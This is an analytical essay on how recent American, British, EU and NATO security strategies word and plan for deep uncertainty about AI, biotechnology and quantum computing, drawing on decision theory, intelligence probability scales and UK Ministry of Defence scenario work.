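# How national security strategies handle deep uncertainty about AI, biotechnology and quantum technology

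## What strategy documents are for, and what deep uncertainty means

A national security strategy is a government's published statement of the dangers it expects, the aims it will pursue and the means it will use. Defence strategies and defence white papers (policy papers that a government lays before its parliament) do the same for the armed forces. The officials who write these documents now have to address, in particular, artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology (the engineering of living things) and quantum technology (which uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and communication). Nobody can forecast with confidence how fast these technologies will develop or how they will affect a country's security. Officials still have to write strategies, because weapons programmes and alliances run for decades and depend on some view of the future.

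### Who writes them, and for whom

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President must send Congress a report on national security strategy every year, on the same day as the budget. A new President must send an additional one within 150 days of taking office. The National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defence policy, typically compiles the report for his signature, according to the U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*.

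Congress created the duty to report on national security strategy in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, a reform aimed mainly at the Defense Department. Snider (1995), in *The National Security Strategy*, gives an insider's account of what followed, since he prepared the 1988 report as an army colonel on the National Security Council's staff. Many in Congress thought the executive branch incapable of coherent planning beyond the short term. Think tanks, former officials and interest groups had also wanted a written strategy. The clause passed because its supporters could agree on requiring a report without agreeing on why they wanted it. Presidents have not kept closely to the timetable. Snider counted six reports in the first eight years, and the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) came out more than ten months after the inauguration.

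Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary of Defense must also produce a national defense strategy every four years that supports the President's. It must set out the "assumed strategic environment", the scenarios the department uses to size its forces, and the major investments of the next five years, including those in technological innovation. The law therefore requires the Pentagon to make assumptions about the future, however little it knows.

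Snider lists five purposes for the President's report, which he says bluntly was never going to be a neutral planning document. The main one outside the executive branch is to give Congress a strategic vision and so "legitimize a rationale for resources". The report also addresses foreign governments, including many that the President seldom meets, and domestic supporters who want to see their issue in a document he has signed. Inside the government, drafting it forces agencies to settle their differences and new appointees to work out what they think. Finally, the report has to support the rest of the President's agenda that year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Strategy* lists three purposes: guiding departments, justifying budget requests, and informing publics at home and abroad. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* (2023) adds persuading a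 bureaucracy that sometimes resists.

National security strategies are also written for voters. The 2025 US strategy opens with a letter to "My fellow Americans", and the White House argues in the introduction that all Americans need to know the country's aims and the reasons for them. A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) objected that adversaries can read the strategy too, and that no chess grandmaster tells his opponent how he plans to win. The British government had domestic and allied audiences on the same day, 24 June 2025. Hansard's *National Security Strategy* (2025) records that the minister Pat McFadden presented the British strategy to the House of Commons while the Prime Minister was at the opening of a NATO summit that was about to agree a target of 5% of GDP for national security by 2035.

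If a government wrote a different paper for each audience, readers would soon compare them, and neither allies nor legislators would give much weight to a promise to allies that was missing from the budget case. A single signed text carries more authority, but it has to serve readers with conflicting interests. Legislators want a threat definite enough to justify spending, allies want reassurance, and the text should not show adversaries where the gaps are. Snider reports that the President's political advisers saw a detailed annual statement as a surefire way to get their boss "hoisted on his own petard".

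Those pressures conflict directly when nobody can forecast a technology. A prediction with a specific date helps the budget request but embarrasses the President if it fails. When a strategy contains only a vague line about AI, the drafters may have known nothing more, failed to agree, or withheld what they knew, and readers can rarely tell which from the line alone.

### The public text, the classified version and the companion document

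Part of the answer may be in a classified version that the public never sees. Since a 2019 amendment, the President's strategy has gone to Congress in classified form and "may include an unclassified summary", so the law does not require a public version. The Secretary of Defense, however, has had to supply both classified and unclassified versions of the defence strategy since December 2022, and the unclassified one may not be just a summary of the other.

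Practice is less clear than the statute. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that Congress asked for a classified defence strategy because the public ones had not spelled out trade-offs, and hoped that secrecy would allow more candour. Yet CSIS still calls the released text an "unclassified summary", the form that the 2022 amendment ruled out, and could not establish whether the Trump administration had produced a classified version of its much-shortened public strategy.

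The President's strategy raised the same doubt a few weeks earlier. Defense One's *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) described an unpublished text with a plan to draw Austria, Hungary, Italy and Poland away from the European Union and a proposal for a new group made up of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. A White House spokeswoman replied that "No alternative, private, or classified version exists". If she was right, the administration had not written the classified report required by the statute, at least as it stood in 2024. Defense One's account would instead mean that the public received a text without its most awkward passages.

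A public strategy can diverge widely from internal planning, as an example from CSIS shows. The 2026 defence strategy does not mention Taiwan, but classified interim guidance from March 2025 had reportedly made preventing a Chinese seizure of Taiwan the Pentagon's sole "pacing scenario", the case against which it measures its forces. Someone who read only the public text might have concluded that the Pentagon had lost interest in Taiwan.

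British legislators probably get less information than American ones. Parliament has a Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, but PoliticsHome's opinion article *Parliament needs better national security briefings* says that select committees depend on the government's candour and have no right of access to information. UK Defence Journal's *MPs warn UK security plans lack clarity and detail* reports that in March 2026 the joint committee asked ministers to explain far more clearly how they would deliver and pay for the 2025 strategy.

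A companion document, unlike either version of the strategy, is a separate official paper that a government publishes alongside it, such as a foresight study or a technology strategy. It has more room and can describe an unpleasant future without committing a minister to it, but it carries less authority, since it may or may not bind policy. A thoughtful chapter on AI in a foresight study is therefore weak evidence that anyone with a budget has planned for the future it describes.

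### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The drafters of the American report due in 1989 had most of these readers in mind, but events in Eastern Europe made parts of the draft obsolete before they could publish it, and the report slipped to March 1990. Snider observes that Congress had implicitly assumed a fairly steady world, with each year's report making small adjustments. Economists and policy analysts have a vocabulary for less stable conditions.

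It starts with the American economist Frank Knight. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, the spread of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. Take an insurer with 10,000 houses on its books, of which one in a thousand burns down each year. It can expect about ten fires, and if each costs £200,000 it needs £200 per house to cover them. In general, with possible outcomes 1 to n, their probabilities p and their losses L, the expected loss is

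$$E = p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots + p_nL_n$$

Under uncertainty in Knight's sense, nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Without such a group, there is no sound way to assign probabilities.

Knight added a reservation, still disputed, that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how a person acts when only a single case is at stake. The person forms an estimate, treats it as odds and acts on it. On that view, a government might as well write down its best probability for each AI outcome and plan accordingly. This seems right as far as it goes, since any decision implies some weighting of the possibilities. But ministers with different estimates have no run of past cases to settle their disagreement, and a strategy document has to remain useful despite it.

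Later writers replaced Knight's two categories with a scale. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), which builds on earlier work by Walker and others, places four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The levels differ in how much people know about four aspects of a problem: the future state of the world, how the system works, the outcomes it will produce, and the weight different people will give to those outcomes.

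| Level | What people know | Everyday example | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough | When the post will come | Vary the inputs a little and see whether the answer changes |
| 2 | A few futures, with probabilities | Which supermarket queue to join | Choose by expected outcome |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether to leave an umbrella in the car | Find a policy that does acceptably in most scenarios |
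| 4 | Many plausible futures, or only the knowledge that one does not know | Which profession to enter | Prepare, watch events and adapt |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty. The number of levels is a convention (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, use five intermediate levels), but the step from level 3 to level 4 matters in practice. At level 3, a planner assumes that a handful of scenarios covers what could happen. Marchau and colleagues warn that the losses may be large if it does not, and that scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual. Their cautionary example is the financial crisis of 2008. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress afterwards that he had "found a flaw in the model" he had relied on for forty years. He had misunderstood how the system worked, which is a more basic error than misjudging the odds of known outcomes.

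The most widely used definition comes from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the Defense Department. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the driving forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. In the insurer's sum, people may dispute which outcomes belong on the list, how likely each one is, and how bad it would be. Disagreement counts as much as ignorance, which suits government because a minister is no better off when confident experts contradict each other.

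A plan built around the best guess may fail when the guess is wrong, so the RAND researchers advised planners to look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best choice in few of them. Finding one takes time and money. Marchau and colleagues think such methods are worth using when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the decision-maker has many options. When the options are few or the odds are well understood, they think ordinary forecasting does nearly as well.

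*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) applies these ideas to defence and describes how organisations lose track of their own doubts. Junior analysts know which sources are unreliable, but their superiors receive a synthesis, and each further summary removes more of the qualifications. The economist Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption. Foresight offices are meant to bring the doubts back. They open with fanfare but often decline because busy colleagues see no use for them. A strategy document is at the top of this chain, so its confident tone may reflect the number of summaries beneath it more than the evidence.

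### Three technologies, three kinds of uncertainty

In a 2005 Scientific American article, the three RAND researchers counted managing novel technology among the problems too complex for definitive prediction. Quantum computing, biotechnology and AI all fit that description, but the missing knowledge is different for each, and a stock phrase such as "emerging and disruptive technologies" hides the difference.

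The main consequence of quantum computing is known, but the date is not. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor the big numbers on which much of the world's encryption depends. Governments know what such a machine would break, and hardly anyone inside them disputes that this would be bad. They also know the remedy, post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Of the four aspects in the scale above, only the state of the future world is seriously in doubt, and the doubt is mostly about the date. That puts the problem at level 2 for an official who trusts the experts' odds on the date and at level 3 for one who does not.

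The general hazard from biotechnology is familiar. Past epidemics have shown what a dangerous pathogen does to a society, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. But planners cannot say who might cause the next disaster, with which agent, on what occasion, or whether it will be deliberate. These unknowns combine into far more than a handful of scenarios, so the problem reaches into level 4. It is still tractable, because some measures, such as disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment, help in many of those scenarios.

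All four aspects of AI are in doubt. Experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, will arrive, and some doubt that the term marks a useful threshold. They also disagree about what form it will take, for example a few dominant systems held by a few companies or states, or cheap copies everywhere. The disputed consequences include faster economic growth, a shift in military power and a loss of human control. How to value the outcomes is contested too, since one official may count the rapid automation of military decisions as an advantage and another as a danger. AI therefore meets every clause of the RAND definition. Some of its uses do not, such as fraud with cloned voices, which police can count much as an insurer counts fires. A government can buy protection against a quantum computer without knowing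 when one will arrive, but its own advisers may not agree on which dangers from AI it should protect against.

Strategy documents use five devices to handle technologies like these. Their writers signal how sure they are through wording, above all the choice between "will", "could" and "may". They use scenarios to describe several possible futures and test plans against them, without claiming that any one will happen. A hedge is an action taken now that limits the loss, or the regret at not having chosen better, if the main expectation proves wrong. Review arrangements set when, or on what evidence, officials must revisit the strategy. Silence is the omission of a technology, or of a risk from it, that readers had reason to expect. It may result from oversight, deadlock or the use of a classified annex.

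## How recent documents word what they do and do not know

Wording is the easiest of these devices to use, and drafters cannot avoid it. Any sentence about what a technology will do commits the government to some degree of confidence, whether or not anyone thought about it.

Four labels help in comparing the documents. A confident assertion is a statement of a technology's effect without any doubt. Stated uncertainty is an admission that the date or the effect is unknown. A named hazard is a harm identified without saying how likely it is. Many sentences about technology are only aims, which set out what a government wants or will pay for. A promise to fund quantum research, for example, makes no claim about what quantum technology will do, though a hurried reader can easily mistake it for one.

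### Five documents side by side

The table applies these labels to the American and British national security strategies of 2025, the British defence review of the same year, and the European Union's defence white paper of March 2025. It also applies them to NATO's Strategic Concept of June 2022, which states the alliance's purpose and main tasks.

| Document | AI | Biotechnology | Quantum technology |
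|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Strategy (2025) | Confident assertion: "will decide the future of military power" | Aim: US standards to "drive the world forward" | Confident assertion, about quantum computing: "will decide the future of military power" |
| UK Strategic Defence Review (2025) | Confident assertion about present uses; stated uncertainty about AGI: "uncertain but shortening" | Named hazard, beside benefits: "avenues for enormous harm" | Named hazard, beside benefits: "potential to break encryption" |
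| UK National Security Strategy (2025) | Aim, with a hazard attached: more computing capacity, and study of the security risks | Named hazard: biosecurity is among the listed threats | Aim: the next phase of a national research programme |
| EU defence white paper (2025) | Confident assertion: one of the "key inputs" to military pre-eminence | Confident assertion: the same words | Confident assertion: the same words |
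| NATO Strategic Concept (2022) | No mention by name | No mention, though biological weapons appear as a threat | No mention by name |

NATO's row is nearly empty partly because of the document's age. Thirty governments agreed the text five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it refers only to "emerging and disruptive technologies" that bring both opportunities and risks. Governments can agree quickly on such a general phrase, and it stays current for a long time. NATO has also published separate strategies on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, so the gap in the main text does not mean that its officials overlooked these fields.

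The EU paper names AI, biotechnology and quantum technology in a single sentence that also covers robotics and hypersonic weapons, and calls them all key inputs for economic growth and military pre-eminence. That is probably true of each technology, but it doesn't help a defence ministry treat them differently. Japan's defence strategy of December 2022, which the government later planned to replace by the end of 2026, is a little more careful. It refers to technologies that "could" become "game changers" in war, which allows for the possibility that they won't.

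Governments differ most over biotechnology. The White House strategy mentions it once, as a field in which American standards should prevail. Britain treats it mainly as a source of danger, and the BBC's *UK must prepare for war scenario, government warns* reports that ministers backed the 2025 strategy with £1 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres.

### The American strategy: certain about AI, unsure about Europe

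The White House strategy mentions AI in five places and quantum computing in two. Most of these passages are either aims or claims about the present. One aim is for cheap energy to help keep the American lead in AI, and one claim is that the Gulf states support America's "superior AI technology".

The strategy's forecast about AI and quantum computing appears in its chapter on Asia, in a passage about research spending. The strategy argues that the United States must invest in the military technologies where its advantages are greatest. It lists undersea, space and nuclear systems, and others that "will decide the future of military power", namely AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems. The passage therefore claims both that these technologies will be decisive and that the United States is already ahead in them.

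Neither claim includes a date, a mechanism or a measure. "Decide" might mean that the side with better AI wins wars, that it deters them, or only that every serious military will need some AI. Nobody could show the sentence to be wrong, because even if stocks of artillery shells decided a war in 2035, it could still be true of later wars.

Quantum computing fits the sentence worst. Among its military effects, governments worry most about codebreaking. That advantage shrinks as rivals adopt post-quantum cryptography, although messages recorded before the switch would stay exposed. A large quantum computer might also help to design new materials. Neither effect seems likely to decide the future of military power on the scale that AI might. Quantum sensors, which could let a submarine or missile navigate without satellites, seem closer to military use, but the strategy refers only to quantum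 computing. The most likely explanation for including quantum computing is that "AI and quantum" has become a stock phrase in Washington and the drafters did not consider each technology separately.

The 2025 US National Security Strategy indicates how likely it considers many of its forecasts, in terms ranging from an "open question" to "certain", but it does not do this for anything it says about technology. It calls it "far from obvious" that certain European countries will have the economies and armed forces to remain reliable allies. It considers it "more than plausible" that some NATO members will have non-European majorities within a few decades, and an "open question" how those countries would then view the alliance. It says that Syria "may stabilize", that the American economy should grow from $30 trillion to $40 trillion in the 2030s only if it stays on a growth path, and that the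 Indo-Pacific's share of world output is "certain to grow". Many of these judgements are contentious, and the one on NATO majorities looks very hard to defend.

This is odd in a document that dwells so much on past overconfidence. The White House accuses American elites of more than three decades of mistaken assumptions about China. Those elites expected open markets and investment to draw Beijing into the existing international order, but, the White House writes, "This did not happen." It also describes free trade as one of several destructive bets. Whatever one makes of the history, it describes governments that planned around a single confident expectation and suffered when it failed. The obvious lesson would be to ask which of today's expectations could fail in the same way, and the one about AI must be high on that list.

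One sentence does leave some room for surprise. It calls for the intelligence agencies to monitor technological advances around the world so that the government can understand threats and vulnerabilities. Three years earlier, the Biden administration's Pentagon had been more open about uncertainty. It wrote in its 2022 defence strategy that it had "considered the risks stemming from inaccurate predictions", a line quoted by Scoblic (2023) in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, a study of nuclear dangers. Scoblic is not much impressed by such statements. He writes that many defence thinkers acknowledge that the future is uncertain, but that this leaves open how anyone prepares for what they have not anticipated. An admission of doubt that doesn't change the plan has little value, though it does give legislators something to ask about.

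### The British documents: where the uncertainty stops

The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) makes uncertainty central. It sets out to identify the country's challenges in "an era of radical uncertainty", a phrase that Reeve (2025), a critic of the strategy writing for the Rethinking Security network, counted six times. Rethinking Security (2026) began its summary of the strategy with the same phrase.

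The phrase "radical uncertainty" refers mostly to other governments. The official description of the strategic context covers growing great power competition, increasingly volatile geopolitics, confrontation with adversaries, competition with other states and cooperation that will become harder. It does not mention technology. In their reply to a parliamentary inquiry, published by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, ministers again applied the phrase to the "current global security environment".

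The joint committee's report gives a broader account, listing rapid developments in AI alongside Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the shift in American priorities as contributors to the era of radical uncertainty. According to the report, the strategy does count the "rapid and uncontrolled pace of emerging technologies" as a threat, but that wording is general enough to cover a chatbot, a gene-editing kit or a cheap drone.

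The strategy's detailed passages on technology consist largely of plans. techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025) lists them at length, including at least twenty times more sovereign computing capacity by 2030, a 100-megawatt data centre that may grow to 500 megawatts, and a national quantum programme that builds on £121 million committed for 2025–26. techUK is the technology industry's trade body, so its summary naturally emphasises money, but it is still notable that all these figures measure what the government will put in rather than what AI or quantum technology might do.

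Doubt appears in two places in techUK's account. The government accepts that complete independence in AI and quantum computing will not always be possible, which is uncertainty about Britain's position in the market. It also commits to advancing understanding of AI's national security risks and to keeping the AI Security Institute, its research body for testing advanced models. Readers can infer from the funding of this research that the government does not know what the risks are, but it does not say so directly.

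The UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) goes further and describes the world as beset by "deep uncertainty". Three outsiders led the review: a former NATO secretary general, a retired general and a foreign policy scholar. The review seems to use the phrase in its everyday sense, to mean a great deal of uncertainty, and does not refer to the RAND definition. Under a heading about "rapid and unpredictable" change, it also says that the collective impact of new technologies will be "highly unpredictable". It therefore leaves the design of the armed forces unfixed.

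A box in the same chapter covers each technology in turn, but it expresses doubt inconsistently. It describes AI as "improving" the quality and speed of decisions, but uses the word "potential" for directed energy weapons, quantum codebreaking, quantum navigation, and the benefits of engineering biology (the design of living systems for practical uses). One of those directed energy weapons, the British laser DragonFire, has already hit targets in the air during trials. A quantum computer able to break modern encryption had yet to be built. "Potential" is accurate for both, but it obscures this difference in progress, which anyone writing a budget would want to know.

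Britain's Strategic Defence Review is more precise about likelihood when it discusses states than when it discusses technologies. It says China is "likely" to go on spying and North Korea will "likely" pursue more nuclear modernisation. It also expects China's arsenal to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030 and says the Arctic may be free of ice every summer by 2040. France's strategic review of July 2025 also gives a date, warning of a particularly high risk of a major war in Europe by 2030. The British review's box on technology gives no dates. This is defensible, because analysts can count missile silos and measure sea ice, then project the trend, but they have no comparable data series for new pathogens.

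The review gives AGI one sentence, which describes forecasts of its arrival as "uncertain but shortening", with "profound implications for Defence". This is probably the most candid statement about advanced AI in any of the five documents, but it contains little detail. It describes the forecasts without giving the review's own view. It also gives no timescale, so someone who thought AGI was three years away could agree with it as easily as someone who thought it was thirty. The review's summary and its chapter on strategic context do not explain what the profound implications would be. Its main recommendation on AI, a shift towards autonomy and AI in conventional forces, would make sense even if AGI never arrived.

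The ministers' part of the document is more confident still. In his foreword, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, writes that whoever gets new technology to their forces "the quickest will win", a line that would fit comfortably into the American strategy. The reviewers say that a new model of land warfare is "aiming to deliver a ten-fold increase in lethality", but in the foreword this aim becomes a promise: "We will create a British Army which is 10x more lethal". The change is a small, clear case, within a single publication, of the uncertainty absorption that Herbert Simon described.

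The review's superlatives also become stronger. Its introduction refers to the greatest change in how war is fought "for more than a century", while its second chapter says technology is changing warfare more profoundly "than at any point in human history". That would rank the present change above the introduction of gunpowder and of nuclear weapons, and the review gives no comparison to support it.

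British officials attach conditions most carefully to promises about spending, where the Treasury will hold them to the wording. The government plans to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP "when fiscal and economic conditions allow", and the Strategic Defence Review recommends adding more reservists "when funding allows".

### How intelligence analysts put numbers on words

Intelligence agencies found long ago that people interpret the same words about probability differently, and they developed a tool to address this. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official,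 who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

The American and British governments now give their analysts a fixed list of terms for expressing probability. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all the US intelligence agencies. The British one, called the probability yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office.

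| US term (Directive 203) | US range | UK term (probability yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
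| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British lists of probability terms do not match exactly. The American list covers every probability from 1% to 99%. The British list has gaps, for example between 35% and 40%, which keep neighbouring terms apart and discourage arguments over a percentage point or two. A British "realistic possibility" means 40–50%, but many ordinary readers would use the phrase for anything they could not rule out. Readers need the scale to interpret the terms correctly, so analysts often print it beside their judgements.

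Directive 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can judge an event very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are poor. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

A fixed scale lets people check an agency's judgements against what happened. They can collect every judgement the agency marked "likely" over ten years and count how many came true. On the American scale, the share should be between 55% and 80%. If it is 30%, the analysts are overconfident. Scoblic cites a similar finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that events political experts thought 100% certain happened only 80% of the time. On the American scale, 80% barely qualifies as "very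 likely", while 100% is above even "almost certain". The experts' expectations were generally no more accurate than those of well-informed amateurs.

A strategy that used these terms could include a sentence like this invented one on quantum computing: "It is unlikely that any state will be able to break today's standard encryption with a quantum computer by 2032. We have low confidence in this judgement." An American reader would know that "unlikely" means a chance between 20% and 45%, and that "low confidence" means better evidence could easily change the estimate. Because the judgement gives an event and a deadline, readers could check it in 2033, unless a state had succeeded and kept it secret. A risk of 20% or more is also enough to justify replacing the encryption now.

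The American claim that AI will decide the future of military power cannot be given a probability band in the same way until someone defines what counts as deciding it. The British sentence on AGI is easier to convert, because the reviewers could have chosen a definition and a year and then given a band. They might well have found that their advisers disagreed on the band. A single band would then have been misleading too, and it would have been more useful to print the range of views, for example that one group of experts said "unlikely" and another "very likely". The main limit of the scales under deep uncertainty is that they can record a judgement precisely but cannot make experts agree on one.

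### Why strategies rarely use the scales

Some of the reasons for leaving out probabilities are legitimate. Strategies contain many aims, which have no probability. Many claims about technology, including the American one, are also too broad to be given a probability, and making them precise would take time and start arguments between departments.

Others are political. Reeve recalls that, up to 2015, British strategies included a matrix that sorted risks into tiers by likelihood and impact. It gave readers a sense of the government's priorities, but it also led to unwelcome questions about why ministers were spending less on some top-tier risks than on others. The 2025 strategy has no such matrix. Reeve wants it back, mainly because he thinks the government has neglected climate change. His argument would apply equally to pandemics or AI, because a ranked list lets outsiders compare a government's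 priorities with its spending.

The joint committee accepted that ministers have to balance openness about threats against the risk of causing alarm or needlessly exposing sensitive information to adversaries. A published estimate of when China could break British codes, for example, would reveal something about what British intelligence had seen. That is a good reason to withhold some numbers, but it applies much less to forecasts drawn from open research, which includes most of what anyone knows about AGI timelines.

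The British government does publish probabilities for some risks. Its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that it plans for, has put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%, without causing panic. The register has treated AI in general as a long-running "chronic" risk, which it does not score in this way. This makes some sense because AGI, unlike pandemics, has no historical record, but it leaves the public without odds for the technology that officials understand least.

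Drafters may have good reason to make plain assertions, because a strategy has to give direction to a very large organisation. The White House argues that a document which mentions every issue becomes bloated, and that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". The British reviewers note that earlier defence reviews promised transformation and seldom delivered it. They want the Ministry of Defence to sign contracts for new commercial technology within three months and to spend at least a tenth of its equipment budget on novel technologies. An official who disliked that plan could use any admission that AI might matter less than expected as an argument against it.

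Confident wording also signals resolve. Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, and the reviewers write that the ability and will of Britain and NATO to fight must be "unequivocally clear". China's national security white paper of May 2025 goes further, presenting the country in its first chapter as a source of certainty and stability in a turbulent world. A rival government whose strategy was full of caveats could look weak by comparison, at least to voters and nervous allies.

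These arguments are sound for promises, because a government controls whether it will invest, defend an ally or replace its encryption, and it gains from being clear about each. But its resolve cannot change how useful AI will be in war. The signal can also backfire. Reeve fears that British talk of inevitable war with Russia could sound aggressive to Moscow when London means it to deter. A statement by the strongest military power that AI will decide the future may similarly persuade others that caution is too dangerous. A single clause is unlikely to reassure anyone, though it is hard to know how much it influences officials in Beijing, who reached similar views years ago.

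Acknowledging uncertainty may not weaken the case for spending, since people pay to insure against fires that will probably never happen. Defence ministries have long asked for money on the same basis. Britain's Strategic Defence Review calls the armed forces the "definitive insurance policy" in case deterrence fails, and ministers have not needed to justify funding them by claiming that war with Russia is certain.

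## Scenarios: how several futures are built and turned into advice

A probability scale suits a single question with a deadline. When officials cannot agree on the questions, or when the answer to one depends on the answers to several others, they often turn to scenarios. It is fairly easy to write a few scenarios, but harder to turn several incompatible futures into advice that a defence ministry can use.

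The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) describes five possible futures for the world out to 2055. The ministry's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (March 2026) turns what those futures have in common into advice for the people who design the armed forces.

### From a horizon scan to five worlds

The work starts with a horizon scan, a broad search for trends and early signs of change. For the 2024 study, the ministry's futures team divided the world into nine regions and five shared spaces, such as the oceans and cyberspace. The team drew on more than 60 research papers and counted over 10,000 people it had engaged with. It included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden.

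The next step is to reduce this material to a few drivers, the forces most likely to shape the future. The team chose six: competition between powers, population change, climate change, technology, economic and energy transition, and inequality. Under these it placed 22 trends, and it graded each one by its likely effect on global security and by how uncertain it was. The team acknowledged that this grading was subjective. It also mapped how the trends affect one another and found that almost all of them were connected, so it warns against extrapolating from one or two indicators.

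The next step is to describe contrasting worlds, often by picking two factors that are both important and uncertain, treating each as an axis, and describing the four corners. The ministry's first axis runs from a world of powerful states to one in which companies, large cities and other groups have taken much of that power. The second runs from cooperation to competition. Because no real future would match a corner exactly, the team wrote five pathways that mix features of the corners.

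| Pathway | What happens | One of the signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| New multilateral accommodation | Climate disruption, a lethal pandemic and other shared threats push rivals to cooperate | Global agreement on technology regulation |
| Current system endures | The United States and its partners preserve the existing order and avoid a major war | New members join NATO |
| Changing spheres of influence | China leads a Eurasian bloc while Western democracies struggle | The renminbi becomes the leading global currency |
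| Conflict and deglobalisation | A regional war has worldwide effects and trade retreats | Arms control talks fail |
| New networked order | States slowly lose control, and companies, cities and crime groups fill the gap | Commercial actors lead on technology regulation |

The five worlds differ in who holds power and how the powers relate to each other. Technology is a driver in all five, but it is not one of the axes, and its general advance is the same in each. The signs to watch that involve technology are mostly about whether the rules come from a global agreement, China or a network of companies. None of the signs is about what AI can do or when a quantum computer might break encryption.

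The team acknowledged that technology was uncertain by listing the pace of research among its "big questions", and it suggested that how societies adapt might matter more than the technical details. That is reasonable for a study of world order, but it causes problems when someone later uses the same five worlds to judge technologies.

### From five worlds to three classes of bet

In the 2040 paper, the ministry's Strategic Foresight Team carried out the last two steps by asking what each of the five pathways would mean for defence and then collecting the features that recurred. It calls these features of the future, such as crowded airspace or weaker encryption, "bets", although in strategy a bet is usually an action that is worthwhile mostly if the main expectation proves right.

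The team sorted its findings into three classes:

- **Good bets** appear consistently in all the futures examined. Force designers should address them directly.
- **Probable bets** appear in many of the futures and have a noticeable effect. Force designers "would be prudent to address" them.
- **"High impact, low probability" bets** are features that the team considers unlikely but far-reaching. Officials should either make contingency plans or consciously accept the risk of having none.

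The list has 14 main good bets, some with several parts, and six bets in each of the other classes. AI, biotechnology and quantum technology appear in different places on the list.

| Feature of the world in 2040 | Class |
|---|---|
| AI becomes a core part of military decision-making | Good bet |
| Quantum computing makes many of today's encryption algorithms obsolete | Good bet |
| Armed forces and others use advanced quantum decryption to intercept communications in real time | Probable bet |
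| Biological engineering, biological data analysis and AI overcome human limitations | Probable bet |
| Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) replaces AGI, and some adopt it before others | High impact, low probability |
| Countries and others respect international law and agree norms for new technology | High impact, low probability |

The two quantum entries are in a sensible order, because decrypting messages in real time requires breaking the encryption and so can't be the more likely of the two. But the team hedges even the good bet, writing that quantum computing "will likely" make many algorithms obsolete. "Likely" means 55–75% on the British probability yardstick. The team doesn't say whether it is using that scale, so readers can't tell whether a "good" bet is nearly certain or closer to two chances in three.

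The biological entry concerns human enhancement, for example through brain-computer interfaces. No bet mentions biological weapons, although elsewhere in the paper the team expects the threat from them to grow. The ministry's fuller text, *GST 7* (2024), had also warned that such weapons might become more prevalent. The summary list covers only the benefits of this technology to soldiers, which is odd given that the government's defence review warned of "enormous harm" from it.

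### What recurrence is worth

It is tempting to read "appears in all five worlds" as "almost certain" and "appears in many" as "more likely than not". Neither follows. Call the five worlds W₁ to W₅, let R stand for every other future, and let X be some feature, such as broken encryption. Then the probability of X is

$$P(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} P(W_i)\,P(X \mid W_i) + P(R)\,P(X \mid R)$$

Each term multiplies the chance of a world by the chance of finding X in it. Counting worlds leaves out the chance of each world. Suppose one world has a 60% chance and the other four have 10% each. A feature found only in those four has a 40% chance, although it appears in "many" of the worlds, while a feature found only in the first has a 60% chance but would not be listed as a probable bet.

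The term for R matters too. The ministry's own team warned in 2024 that the world might end up with a very different order from any it had described. If the chance of that is 30%, a feature that is certain in all five worlds has at least a 70% chance overall, and how much higher the figure goes depends on how likely the feature is in the futures the team didn't describe.

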